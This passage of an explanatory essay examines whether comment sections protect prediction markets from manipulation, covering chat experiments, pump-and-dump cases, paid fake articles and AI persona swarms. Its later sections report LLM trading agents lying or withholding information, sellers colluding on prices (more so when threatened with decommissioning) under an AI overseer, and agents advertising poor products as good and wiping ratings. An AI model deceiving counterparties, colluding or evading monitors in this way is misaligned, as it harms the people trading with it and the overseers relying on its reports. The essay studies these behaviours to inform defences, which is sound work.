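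The version with insiders is the most relevant to rumors. Two of the twelve traders knew exactly what the asset would pay, and the other ten knew nothing. The insiders had much more to lose by sharing, yet about three-quarters of their messages were truthful. The uninformed traders sent many messages, largely at random, which may have drowned out the good information. Chat improved prices slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. *Let's Chat…* (2024), the journal version of the study, identifies this as the main limit on the benefits of communication.

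A prediction market's comment section combines several of these features. People write freely while trading is open, a few may know a great deal, and most know only what they have read in the news. So the drop from 57 to 19 percent looks like an upper limit on what a real comment section could do.

### Chat about an asset everyone understands

Several other experiments found little or no benefit. Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, ran 72 markets in China, each with eight traders and an asset that lasted 15 periods. In half of them, traders could write to everyone at any time. Every trader received the same full description of the asset's payoffs, so nobody had private information. In markets like these, traders often push prices far above what the asset will pay.

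Luengo and colleagues compared three kinds of asset. The most complicated one paid dividends while traders also earned interest on their cash. Its price was off by an average of 100 percent of its value without chat and 59 percent with chat, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. For a simpler asset with a constant value, the average error was 61 percent without chat and 39 percent with it. For one whose value fell over time, it was 34 percent without chat and 49 percent with it. Neither difference was significant. The comparison is also weakened because trading periods were a minute longer in the markets with chat, and some of the markets without chat dated from 2019.

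A language model sorted the messages by topic. In markets for the complicated asset, about 39 percent of messages were about trading strategy when prices were far from the true value, compared with about 20 percent when they were closer. Traders in the badly priced markets urged one another on with messages like "go go go", while those in the others asked about cash and holdings and debated what a fair price would be. Across all three assets, traders in the badly priced markets were also more likely to call the asset undervalued, even when it was already overpriced. Hype may have raised prices, or rising prices may have made traders enthusiastic. The experiment can't show which, because the traders chose what to talk about.

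In *Does communication matter in experimental asset markets?*, García-Gallego and Neugebauer (2025) put traders into chat groups whose members earned money as a team. Chat did not reduce mispricing, whether group members were friends or strangers, but groups that talked about coordination and risk tended to perform better. A group can evidently benefit from private chat without making prices more accurate.

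Two older studies reviewed by Luengo and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Hargreaves Heap and Zizzo found no evidence that an anonymous chat room reduced mispricing. Steiger and Pelster let traders either "like" one another's trades or talk face to face in a large hall. They found that bubbles, in which prices stay well above an asset's value, were larger when traders talked in person.

### When chat stopped false alarms

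Oechssler, Schmidt and Schnedler (2007), in *Asset Bubbles without Dividends*, expected chat to cause bubbles and found the opposite. Ten traders bought and sold five assets over ten trading "days". At the end, each asset paid a random amount that averaged 70. One randomly chosen asset paid an extra 80 and another an extra 40, so the expected payouts of the five assets always averaged 94.

In one version, everyone knew there were no insiders. In another, there was a 50 percent chance that one trader had learned which asset would pay one of the two bonuses. The last version kept that chance and also let traders write to everyone for a minute before trading on each day except the first. The chat showed each writer's current wealth, in case people paid more attention to successful traders.

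The researchers counted a bubble whenever the average price of the five assets stayed more than 10 percent away from 94 for at least three days. Bubbles occurred in 4 of 18 rounds when there could be no insider, in 11 of 18 when there could be one, and in only 3 of 18 when traders could also chat. The researchers also counted "mirages", in which an asset's price looked as if somebody had inside information when nobody did. Mirages appeared in 12 of 18 rounds without chat and in 5 of 18 with it. Each version had only six groups of traders, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the differences are large.

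Many attempts at manipulation try to create a mirage. Someone may buy heavily, for example, hoping that others will mistake the rising price for a sign that a well-informed trader is buying. Chat may help because other traders can say that they see no reason for the rise. In one round, prices correctly showed which asset would pay the extra 80, and a trader pointed out that the other four must then be worth less. No bubble formed in that round or in the later rounds of the session. Rounds without a bubble also averaged 108 messages, compared with 54 in rounds with one, though this is only a correlation.

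The insiders contributed little to this. They mostly kept quiet about what they knew and bought their preferred asset gradually. Oechssler and colleagues found no evidence that they used the chat to mislead anyone. The other traders therefore faced little deliberate deception and mainly needed the chat to clear up honest misunderstandings. The 2011 journal version, *On the Ingredients for Bubble Formation*, again concludes that communication discouraged bubbles.

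### Why the results differ

Luengo and colleagues offer two explanations for their weaker results. The Corgnet and Oechssler experiments both included insiders, and chat may have calmed suspicions about them. Traders in those experiments also chatted before trading, while traders in Luengo's experiment chatted throughout, which may have encouraged speculation.

Neither explanation accounts for everything. Corgnet and colleagues' main experiment had no insiders in the usual sense, since each trader held an equally small piece of information, and chat had its largest effect there. Their traders also benefited from chatting during trading, though less than from chatting beforehand, so timing seems to explain part of the difference.

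Whether traders have anything to tell one another probably matters more. In Corgnet and colleagues' markets, every trader lacked a fact that half of the traders had, and a two-word message could supply it. In Luengo and colleagues' markets, everyone already had all the facts, and traders could only help one another understand them. Chat seemed to help most with the asset that was hardest to understand, which fits this explanation.

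The lifetime of the asset may also matter. Each of Corgnet's assets paid out after five minutes of trading, so a buyer who paid too much soon lost money. An asset that lasts for 15 periods gives people time to buy at a price they know is too high and sell to someone else at an even higher one. Traders can then profit by talking the price up, and listeners may knowingly go along with it. Among prediction-market contracts, one on an election two years away leaves far more time for such speculation than one on tomorrow's inflation figure.

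The form of the chat also matters. Traders limited to three fixed messages can still lie, but they can't urge each other on with messages like "go go go". Corgnet and colleagues point to a similar pattern outside the laboratory. The tone of articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with active editors, predicted later stock returns and company earnings, while studies of open message boards had mixed results.

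### Whom do followers believe?

Traders in these experiments spoke to one another as equals, but on a real platform one person may have thousands of followers. *Trading on Hearsay*, by Halim, Riyanto and colleagues, studied this with an "influencer" who had private information about an asset and could message followers about it. Some influencers had a short investment horizon and others a long one. Followers traded as short-term influencers recommended, and these messages moved the price, especially when the trading system was more transparent. Followers ignored messages from long-term influencers, which had no effect on the price.

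Short-term investors can have more reason to be truthful than long-term investors, though people often regard long-term investors as more trustworthy. A short-term investor who has bought an undervalued asset needs the price to rise soon, and can speed this up by telling others the truth. A long-term investor can wait for the asset to pay out and meanwhile buy more from people who don't know what it is worth, so has a reason to mislead them. The followers' behavior fits this reasoning, as do earlier theoretical predictions, which the experiment confirmed.

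Prices were no more accurate overall when the influencer had a short horizon than when followers ignored the messages, so an influencer can apparently move a market without making its prices more accurate. The followers' reason for trusting the influencer also holds only if the influencer has real information, as those in the experiment did. Someone who buys a contract, invents a story about it and plans to sell within the hour also has a short horizon, so followers who trust short-term investors in general would be easy to deceive. People have run frauds of this kind through real forums.

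### Accuracy is not resistance to manipulation

Nearly all the liars in these experiments were ordinary traders who wanted to earn a little more. None of the experiments included someone with a large budget who wanted the price to be wrong, like the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' study. The experiments therefore show whether talk helps honest people combine what they know, but they are weaker evidence of whether it stops a determined opponent.

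Corgnet and colleagues' results on earnings come closest to measuring the cost of manipulation. Lying was profitable without blocking and scores. With both in place it was not, so a manipulator would have had to profit elsewhere or not at all. But the researchers did not measure how much money someone would have needed to hold the price at a false level, with or without chat.

The two motives for honesty are also weaker in a manipulator. Someone who sets out to spread false reports probably doesn't mind lying much, and someone with a disposable account has little reputation to lose. Software that writes the messages also lets one person do the work of many without telling each lie personally. In the formula above, both D and R would then be close to zero, and any lie that moved the price would be worth telling. Blocking could still help, because it limits how many people read the lie.

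Traders in the main experiment could also check claims unusually easily. Six people held each hint, so a false message conflicted with what several others knew. If someone posts on a market's comment page that a mayor is in hospital, there may be nobody there who can confirm or deny it. The version of the experiment with two insiders is closer to that situation, because most traders couldn't judge what they read, and chat made no clear difference there.

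Discussion might even weaken the defense that prices already have, which depends on people working to find out the truth. Corgnet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Halim, Riyanto and Roy in which traders had to pay for information and then shared it honestly with their contacts, so well-connected traders could wait for others to pay. Sharing spreads information more widely, but if everyone expects somebody else to phone the mayor's office to check a claim, nobody may do it. This problem could not arise in the other chat experiments because the information was free.

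Finally, each participant had only one account, which protected the reputation score. On average, a trader who sent only misleading messages lost about 27 points, meaning that roughly three of the eleven other traders had blocked them. One person with three accounts could therefore have lowered a completely honest trader's score by the same amount by blocking them from each account.

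## When does an open forum help the manipulator instead?

Most of the liars in the chat experiments held some real information and wanted to earn slightly more from it. On a public forum, someone can buy a contract, post invented reasons for others to want it, and then sell it at a higher price to people who believed the posts. In the stock market this is known as a pump-and-dump. The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' laboratory market needed the price to stay wrong, but this kind of manipulator needs it to be wrong only long enough to sell.

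### Buy, post, sell

In September 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a fraud case against Jonathan Lebed, a 15-year-old from New Jersey. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Jonathan G. Lebed* (2000), he had carried out the same scheme eleven times in under six months, mostly with little-traded shares in very small companies.

One of these companies was Man Sang Holdings. On December 30, 1999, only 100 of its shares changed hands, and the price closed at about $1.13. On January 5, Lebed bought 18,000 shares for between $1.38 and $2.00 each, about 30 percent of that day's trading, and the price closed at $1.81. Shortly before midnight he posted messages on Yahoo! Finance calling the company "the most undervalued stock in history" and predicting a price above $20 "very soon". The next day more than a million shares changed hands, the price reached $4.69, and Lebed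 sold all his shares for around $3.81 to $4.00 each, making $34,959. The company had published no news that could explain the rise.

Three weeks later the price was back at $2.25. Lebed bought the shares again, made the same prediction, and earned another $37,901. He used several invented names for each scheme, so readers may not have connected the second prediction with the first.

Lebed neither admitted nor denied the findings. He paid $285,000, which covered his $272,826 profit from the eleven trades plus interest. He kept about half a million dollars in profit, according to the Associated Press' *Teen still profited after SEC fraud fine*. The settlement took back little more than the SEC said he had gained, so it would deter only someone who expected to get caught nearly every time.

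### What a false post saves

An invented example shows how much a forum can reduce the cost of moving a price. It uses the automated dealer described earlier, with b at 100 and a true probability of 50 percent. Someone who trades alone to raise the price from 50 to 60 cents spends $22.31 and loses $2.04 on average.

Suppose the manipulator instead buys only eight shares for $4.08, which raises the price to 52 cents, and then posts a false story. Readers who believe it buy until the price reaches 60 cents. The manipulator then sells the eight shares back for $4.73, which lowers the price to 58 cents. If nobody believes the story, the manipulator is left with shares worth about $4.00.

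| | Trading alone | False post, readers believe it | False post, readers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator's own money | $22.31 | $4.08 | $4.08 |
| Highest price | 60 cents | 60 cents | 52 cents |
| Average result for the manipulator | −$2.04 | +$0.64 | −$0.08 |

The believers now provide most of the money and take most of the risk. A failed post costs the manipulator 8 cents and a successful one earns 64, so posting is profitable unless honest replies defeat at least about eight posts in nine. A larger subsidy from the market's sponsor would multiply the gain and the loss equally, so it would not change this threshold, but the believers would need more money to move the price as far.

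The example leaves out the time spent writing, the accounts and the risk of punishment. It also assumes that the manipulator persuades other traders and exits the position before anyone objects.

### Why anyone listens

Readers may have good reason to follow rumors. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has real information but little money. The investor buys, spreads a vague version of the tip, and lets followers move the price. Because the tip is vague, the followers sometimes push the price too far. The investor can tell when this happens and profits again by trading in the other direction. The followers also make money on average, at the expense of uninformed people who trade for other reasons.

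If rumors are often worth following, a liar can hide among people with real tips. Benabou and Laroque (1992) argue in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because private information is unreliable and even honest speakers make mistakes.

Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, sets out the model in a few equations. An asset will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal chances. A speaker receives private information that is right with probability p, and announces good or bad news. Traders believe that the speaker is honest with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho). A dishonest speaker passes on the information truthfully with probability q and reverses it the rest of the time. After good news, the asset's price is:

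π = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

The part in square brackets is how often a dishonest speaker's announcements are right, either because the speaker truthfully reports correct information or lies about wrong information.

Suppose p is 80 percent, q is 75 percent, and traders think the speaker is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Even a dishonest speaker is then right 65 percent of the time, so the price rises from 50 to 72.5 cents after good news and falls to 27.5 cents after bad news. Suppose a dishonest speaker learns that the asset will probably pay nothing and is therefore worth 20 cents on average. The speaker could announce this honestly, sell at 27.5 cents and gain 7.5 cents a share, or lie, sell at 72.5 cents and gain 52.5 cents a share.

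The lie will probably turn out to be wrong, and traders will then trust the speaker less. Their new estimate that the speaker is honest is:

After a correct announcement: ρ × p / π

After a wrong announcement: ρ × (1 − p) / (1 − π)

In the example, one wrong announcement lowers the estimate from 50 to 36 percent. The speaker's next piece of good news would still raise the price to about 70 cents, and three correct announcements in a row would return the estimate to just over 50 percent. If the speaker's information were perfect (p = 100 percent), one wrong announcement would reduce the estimate to zero. Likewise, in the main experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, a message that contradicted the asset's value exposed its sender. But on a real forum, a false report about a company or a candidate can pass for an honest mistake.

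### Starting again under a new name

Benabou and Laroque's speaker has only one identity. Mitts points out that authors who use pen names can drop a discredited name and start again with whatever trust the market gives newcomers. In the example, a speaker whose credibility has fallen to 36 percent would gain by switching names if traders give every newcomer 50 percent.

Traders could refuse to believe anyone who writes under a pen name, but they would lose useful information. Some people use pen names because their employers forbid them to publish under their own, and others because they fear a lawsuit from the company they criticize, even if what they write is true.

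Mitts tested these ideas on articles from the investment site Seeking Alpha that argued for betting against particular companies. The main comparison covered 2,900 articles published between 2010 and 2017 about companies worth at least $2 billion, and it matched pseudonymous articles to similar ones by authors who gave their real names. Share prices fell about 1 percent around publication for both kinds. After pseudonymous articles, about 31 percent of the fall had reversed by the fifth trading day. Trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, also rose around publication. Mitts estimates the total mispricing after 1,720 pseudonymous articles at more than $20.1 billion.

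The evidence doesn't identify who traded. Mitts acknowledges this but notes that few people apart from the author could have known that an article was coming. The short seller Carson Block rejects the conclusion. In *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), he argues that Mitts's own data suggest that investors largely considered the articles correct. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Block profits from bets against companies and Mitts consults on legal cases about such campaigns.

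Most of the price drop remained after five days, and Mitts found that betting alongside the pseudonymous authors was profitable on average. Many of the articles therefore probably contained something true. This supports Block's claim that pseudonymous critics are often right, but it also fits Benabou and Laroque's model, in which occasional lies are profitable because most of what people hear is true.

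### What happened on message boards

Antweiler and Frank (2004), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, found that ordinary online conversation about large companies had a statistically significant effect on returns, but one too small to matter much economically. They collected about 1.5 million messages about 45 companies, posted in 2000 on Yahoo! Finance and another board, Raging Bull, and used a program to classify each one as advice to buy, hold or sell. The messages did help predict how much prices would swing. However, Antweiler and Frank deliberately set manipulation aside and chose heavily traded shares, where one person's posts are least likely to move the price.

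Their companion study, *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns* (2002), covered more than 35 million messages about thousands of companies of all sizes. Each month they sorted shares by the number of messages posted about them the previous month. The most discussed fifth went on to earn unusually poor returns. Pump-and-dump schemes would produce this pattern, since prices drop after the manipulators sell. Ordinary disagreement would too, because betting against a share is harder than buying it, so optimists may push the price of a much-debated share too high. Manipulation should mostly affect small companies, but Antweiler and Frank also found poor returns among the most discussed large ones, so ordinary disagreement probably explains at least part of the pattern.

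Smaller companies are easier targets. *Online talk*, a study of the ten most discussed stocks on another site in 2005 and 2006, found that posters there preferred thinly traded shares in tiny companies, the kind of shares Lebed bought.

### Paid articles and the comments below them

Researchers seldom know for certain which posts were dishonest, but an SEC investigation gave them a chance to find out. In April 2017 the agency brought civil fraud charges over schemes in which companies secretly paid writers to praise their shares on investment sites. It charged 27 companies and individuals, and more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the companies had not paid the writer, according to Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News*.

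In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied 171 of these false articles, written by 20 authors about 47 companies. In the three days after publication, trading in the company's shares rose by over 50 percent more than after genuine articles on the same site. Among the smallest tenth of companies, share prices rose by an average of 8 percent over six months, but within a year they had fallen to about 2.5 percent below where they started. The effect on trading was also concentrated among the smallest companies, and large ones showed no significant response.

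These articles had comment sections, so readers could have challenged them. Kogan and colleagues found that commenters used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often after the SEC announced its investigation, but that their use of these words did not help distinguish false articles from genuine ones. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, a separate study of the same crackdown, also found no evidence that commenters could detect the fakes. Seeking Alpha's editors were only slightly better at detecting them.

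These results are among the most direct evidence on open discussion as a defense, and they are discouraging. Unlike many traders in the chat experiments, readers of an article about a tiny company usually had nothing to compare it with, and the author had tried to sound well informed.

The two studies disagree about how badly the articles misled the market. The second found that prices reacted less to fake articles than to genuine ones and concluded that the market priced them correctly. It also found a smaller increase in trading after fake articles, while Kogan and colleagues found a larger one. Company size may explain part of the disagreement, since an average across all companies could hide large pricing errors in the smallest.

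The second study also found that machine-learning programs could recognize the fakes from their language. Kogan and colleagues' program made few mistakes on the articles it could classify with high confidence, but those were a minority. Both studies used articles from before large language models became widely available, so programs trained on them may not recognize machine-written fakes.

After the public learned about the paid articles, people also reacted less to honest ones. In the study's published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), trading in small companies fell by 23.5 percent after the SEC's announcement. The earlier draft found no similar fall in trading after articles in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, which suggests that investors lost trust in the investment sites specifically. The managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment also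 disregarded good information when they suspected manipulation. Exposing one manipulator may therefore make a forum less useful to everyone else.

### One person with many voices

Lebed's messages were easy to recognize as a campaign because he posted the same text hundreds of times. Platforms have long looked for coordinated accounts by searching for groups that behave too similarly to be independent. Language models make it easy to avoid such repetition.

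Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate across several platforms. One person could run thousands of such personas. Each could take part in a community for months, learn its slang, and build a history before its operator used it to deceive anyone.

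The paper calls the likely result synthetic consensus, meaning the appearance of broad agreement among accounts that one actor controls. It works because people reasonably treat several independent opinions as stronger evidence than one. Suppose three unrelated speakers, each right 65 percent of the time, all announce good news about a contract priced at 50 cents. A reader who combines their opinions should raise the estimated probability of a payout from 50 to about 86 percent. If one person with the same record runs all three accounts, the right estimate is only 65 percent. A reader who believes the accounts are independent therefore overestimates by about 21 points, even if every account has an honest-looking history.

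Benabou and Laroque's argument is also more worrying when personas are easy to create and maintain. Building a credible record used to take months of a person's attention, so a manipulator had a reason to protect it. Someone who runs hundreds of personas can discredit one and still have the rest.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They expect campaigns that combine human and AI work to come first, with people providing strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, and models providing volume, translation and variety. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Experiments suggest that small, freely available models running on ordinary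 hardware reduce the time and cost of writing short political messages in a particular persona's voice, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign.

Large numbers of fake accounts also don't guarantee influence. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the cost and slowness of human labor limited the campaign.

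The Russian result is less reassuring for a small prediction market. In a market with a few dozen trades a day, convincing three or four people of something for an hour may be enough to move the price, whereas changing an election requires persuading many voters and keeping them persuaded until they vote.

Defenders could use AI agents too, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms would cancel out malicious ones. Honest agents can't impersonate people, and platforms tend to reward posts that provoke outrage or fear. Traders can at least profit from correcting a false claim, though they earn very little in a small market.

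One recommended defense is to look for signs of coordination among accounts instead of judging whether each message is true. Detection isn't expected to stop every swarm, but the aim is to make attacks more complicated, more expensive and easier to discover.

### The timing condition

Even a convincing reply protects traders from a pump-and-dump only if it comes before the manipulator has sold.

In the invented example, readers who believe the false post pay $18.23 for 32.5 shares worth $16.27 on average, an expected loss of $1.96. If someone refutes the post after the manipulator has sold, the manipulator still keeps 64 cents of that, and whoever trades the price back down to the correct 50 cents earns the other $1.32. If the refutation comes before the sale and the price returns to where it began, the manipulator loses a few cents on the shares.

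Lebed posted his messages about Man Sang late in the evening and sold the next day, so readers had very little time to check his claim, and most of it was at night. The SEC's order came more than seven months after his last trade. It recovered the money and may have discouraged others, but it came too late to warn the people who bought his shares.

The false Los Angeles poll of August 2026 left a similar gap. Prices moved within minutes, but the polling firm took days to admit that it had made up its polls. Anyone who had bought beforehand could have sold long before then, though nobody is known to have done so. The journalists who kept the polls out of their databases protected users of those databases, but not traders who had seen the post.

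Readers also have to believe the correction. In 2018 a pseudonymous article on Seeking Alpha alleged that Farmland Partners might have made up its earnings and was at risk of insolvency. The company called the claims "false and materially misleading", but its share price fell about 40 percent, according to *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*. The company had an obvious interest in denying fraud, and investors had no quick way to check its accounts.

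Independent information works better, and it often arrives on a known date. Researchers examined 125,475 articles from investment sites and found that writers of fake ones published more in the days before a company's quarterly earnings report, when uncertainty and public attention are both high (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Once the report is out, fake articles lose their effect. Many prediction-market contracts have similar dates, such as the publication of an inflation figure or an official election count. Forum moderators could watch most closely just before these dates, when false posts reach the most readers and the real answer is not yet available.

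The timing condition applies to manipulators who want to sell. A campaign that wants voters or journalists to see a high price may never sell. Even a late correction hurts the campaign, because it shortens the time the price is wrong and raises the cost of keeping it high. A comment section could therefore defend fairly well against political manipulation but poorly against someone who wants a quick profit.

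Market operators can also restrict manipulators directly. Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when nobody can easily check whether someone is telling the truth. On a prediction market, a comparable rule could require people who post about a contract to disclose their holdings, or to wait a day before selling so that other traders have time to check the claim. The rule would work only if the platform could tell when the same person controlled the account posting the story and the account holding the contracts.

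## Does discussion help when the traders are AI agents?

The traders in the chat experiments were all people, and so were the readers of Lebed's posts. AI agents might use a comment section better than people, since they can read every message and work through what each one implies. They might also use it worse, because they act on whatever text their operators or other traders give them.

### Three agents and one contract

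The most direct test is by Galanis. Three AI agents take turns trading a contract with an automated dealer that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. The contract pays £1 if a company's profits pass a certain level, which depends on the answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in one country will exceed a million. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each agent privately learns one or two of the answers, and together they always know enough to work out what the contract will pay.

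A market lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one agent trading in each. In about half the markets, agents could post a public comment when they traded. They also wrote private notes that they could reread on later turns.

Galanis set four levels of difficulty. The last column gives the median market's price for the correct outcome, where £1 is perfect and 50p is no better than a coin toss.

| Level | What each agent knows | The contract pays if | Actual answers | Price of the correct outcome |
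|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own answer | At least two answers are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Nearly £1 |
| Medium | Its own answer | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | Nearly £1 |
| Hard | Its own answer | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 73p |
| Very hard | The other two agents' answers | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50p |

At the easy level, an agent that knows one answer is yes should trade until the price is 75p, because there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the other answers is also yes. The second agent can infer the first agent's yes from the 75p price, add its own, and raise the price to £1.

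At the hardest level, each agent sees two yeses. The contract pays if the missing answer is no and is worthless if it is yes, so the first agent leaves the price at 50p. This shows the others that it didn't see two noes, because it would then have sold until the price was zero. If the second agent also leaves the price at 50p, the third can combine these clues and conclude that all three answers are yes. This is a version of a famous logic puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognized it while trading.

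The first wave, in January 2026, covered 1,772 markets and eight models, which Galanis arranged in twelve teams. The weaker teams' prices ended near 75p at both the hard level, where the contract paid £1, and the hardest, where it paid nothing, so their apparent success at the hard level was probably luck. People also struggle to reason about what others know, and in the experiments Galanis reviews, most managed no more than two steps.

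Galanis also started markets at 30p, 50p or 70p to see whether a misleading starting price would last. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, though the test could have missed a sizable one. At the hardest level, the worst markets did worse when they started closer to the truth.

### Why theory predicts that comments won't matter

Comments made no significant difference to accuracy. Galanis estimates that the experiment would usually have detected an effect of about 7 percent of the standard deviation of the pricing errors, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

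Theory predicts this result. Galanis chose what economists call separable contracts, for which trading alone should eventually reveal everything the traders jointly know. Suppose Ann and Ben have each secretly tossed a fair coin, and a contract pays £1 if both coins landed heads. If Ann has tails, she sells until the price is zero. If she has heads, she sets the price at 50p. Ben can then tell that she has heads, and he moves the price to £1 or zero depending on his own coin.

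Now suppose the contract pays if the two coins match. Whichever side Ann's coin shows, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ben's matches, so she leaves the price at 50p. Ben learns nothing from this and does the same. The price never moves, even though together they know the answer. This contract is non-separable, which means that for some set of starting beliefs, there is a price that every trader considers exactly right whatever they have privately learned, although the contract may turn out to be worth something else. A real contract on whether the same party will win both houses of Congress is close to non-separable when both races are toss-ups.

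Ostrovsky (2012) proved that the price of a separable contract always ends up reflecting the traders' combined information, even if they trade strategically. The argument extends to markets with comments, because if the price settles at a wrong value, at least one trader can expect to profit by moving it, whatever the others say. For any non-separable contract, *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) shows that the price reveals nothing under some beliefs and strategies.

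In the matching-coins market, Ann could solve the problem by writing "I have heads" if Ben believed her. A second contract on Ann's coin alone would also work, because her trades would move its price to £1 or £0. Whether a contract is separable also depends on who knows what (*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, 2024). If Ann could see both coins, the matching contract would be separable too.

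Galanis's result therefore doesn't show that discussion is useless where prices can't combine traders' information, because the experiment included no such contract. The result is less reassuring about the harder levels, where comments could have helped because the agents plainly fell short of the perfect rationality the theory assumes. At the hardest level, one honest comment would have been enough, because if the first agent had revealed the two answers it could see, the second would have known all three. Galanis measured the effect of comments across all four levels together, and the typical market at the two easier levels was already right, so a modest benefit at the hardest level could have gone unnoticed.

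### What the agents wrote

The agents seldom shared enough in their comments for discussion to help much. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40, and the notes were longer on average in 99 percent of markets. Galanis calls this hoarding information. Length is only a rough measure of secrecy, however, because a short comment such as "my answer is yes" can still reveal what an agent knows.

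As a more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that had traded, judged whether each comment revealed, withheld or lied about the agent's private information. Agents withheld or lied more at the three harder levels, where honesty would have helped most, than at the easy one.

The agents were most secretive in the first round and more likely to tell the truth in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market. Galanis concludes that they were reacting to familiar round numbers and not planning ahead. An agent has nothing to lose by revealing its information once it has made its last trade, but the agents also opened up in round 6 of nine-round markets, when they still had trades to make. In a six-round market, the first agent trades for the last time in round 4 and the second in round 5, and neither became much more open then. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to the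 third agent, so the pattern might partly reflect its position in the order.

Telling agents to maximize their profits over the whole market, instead of one round at a time, made no reliable difference to what they wrote. But in a further 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the agents a summary of the first wave, including the finding that comments don't affect accuracy. Their comments became less honest, and prices did not improve.

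### Stronger models hesitate more

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compared with January, the share of markets that ended within 10p of the truth rose from 69 to 81 percent at the easy level, from 69 to 100 percent at the medium level, and from 44 to 51 percent at the hard level, but fell from 19 to 17 percent at the hardest level.

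The stronger models failed differently on the hardest markets. In January, 30 percent of these markets ended within 10p of the wrong answer. In April only 10 percent did, while the share ending near 50p rose from 38 to 66 percent. A price of 50p is safer than a confident error for someone who relies on it, but it contains no information. If the agents are too unsure to push back, 50p is also where a manipulator can most cheaply move the price in the direction they want. Newer models released since then may do better.

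### When agents talk among themselves

Agents can also use messages to gain at someone else's expense. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all AI agents. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices.

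Sellers who could talk coordinated more, according to another model that scored their private reasoning. They asked for more than $90, and their asking prices grew more alike over the 30 rounds. Completed trades averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. The sellers who talked earned less in total, about $451 compared with $613, probably because buyers refused the higher prices. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons. Talking clearly changed how the sellers behaved, but this experiment doesn't show that collusion raised their earnings.

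Monitoring helped only when nothing else pushed the sellers to collude. When an AI overseer read their messages and could restrict them to five characters, the average trade price fell to $86.24. In other sessions, sellers received a message in the chief executive's name warning that they would be "decommissioned" if their profit margins were too low. The price rose to $96.26, and it was $96.16 when the overseer was also watching. Closing the message channel wouldn't rule out collusion either. Agrawal and colleagues review earlier work in which pricing algorithms learned to coordinate without messages.

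Sellers in the metals market wrote only to one another, so their channel was more like a private group chat among traders than a comment section, where the people who stand to lose can at least read what the others write.

### Lies with and without a penalty

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied lies told directly to buyers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could advertise a poor product as a good one and make $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one. Buyers learned a product's quality only after paying, and could then leave a rating.

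With ratings alone, about 46 of the 357 products sold in an average run were poor ones that the seller had advertised as good. Sellers could also wipe their ratings and start again, and did so about eleven times per run, much as pseudonymous authors drop a discredited name.

In another version, sellers could stake $8 on an advertised claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest $4 when p exceeds 1/4. With this option, false sales fell to 14 out of about 462. This works partly because buyers can check the product after paying. A trader who reads a false report about a mayor may not be able to check it until the market closes, but a platform could hold a stake until then.

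Lei and colleagues also designed an experiment in which sellers tell one another, before each round, whether they plan to be honest. They have published the design but no results. They predict that the announcements will carry no information, because they are cheap talk and one seller's choices don't affect another's profits in this market.

In some sessions, the researchers posted alarming business news, such as a rise in platform fees, to the sellers' channel. With ratings alone, sellers in these sessions made about 7 to 10 false sales per run, far fewer than 46. Communication may have made sellers more honest, but the cause is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in the comparison group could also communicate.

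### A market against a debate

The agents that commented in these experiments were trading for profit. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, instructed some agents to push the group toward the wrong answer. Ten agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions that often mislead people. In one arrangement they traded with an automated dealer, and in the other they debated without trading. An honest agent working alone chose correctly 70.2 percent of the time.

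| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Correct in the market | Correct in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
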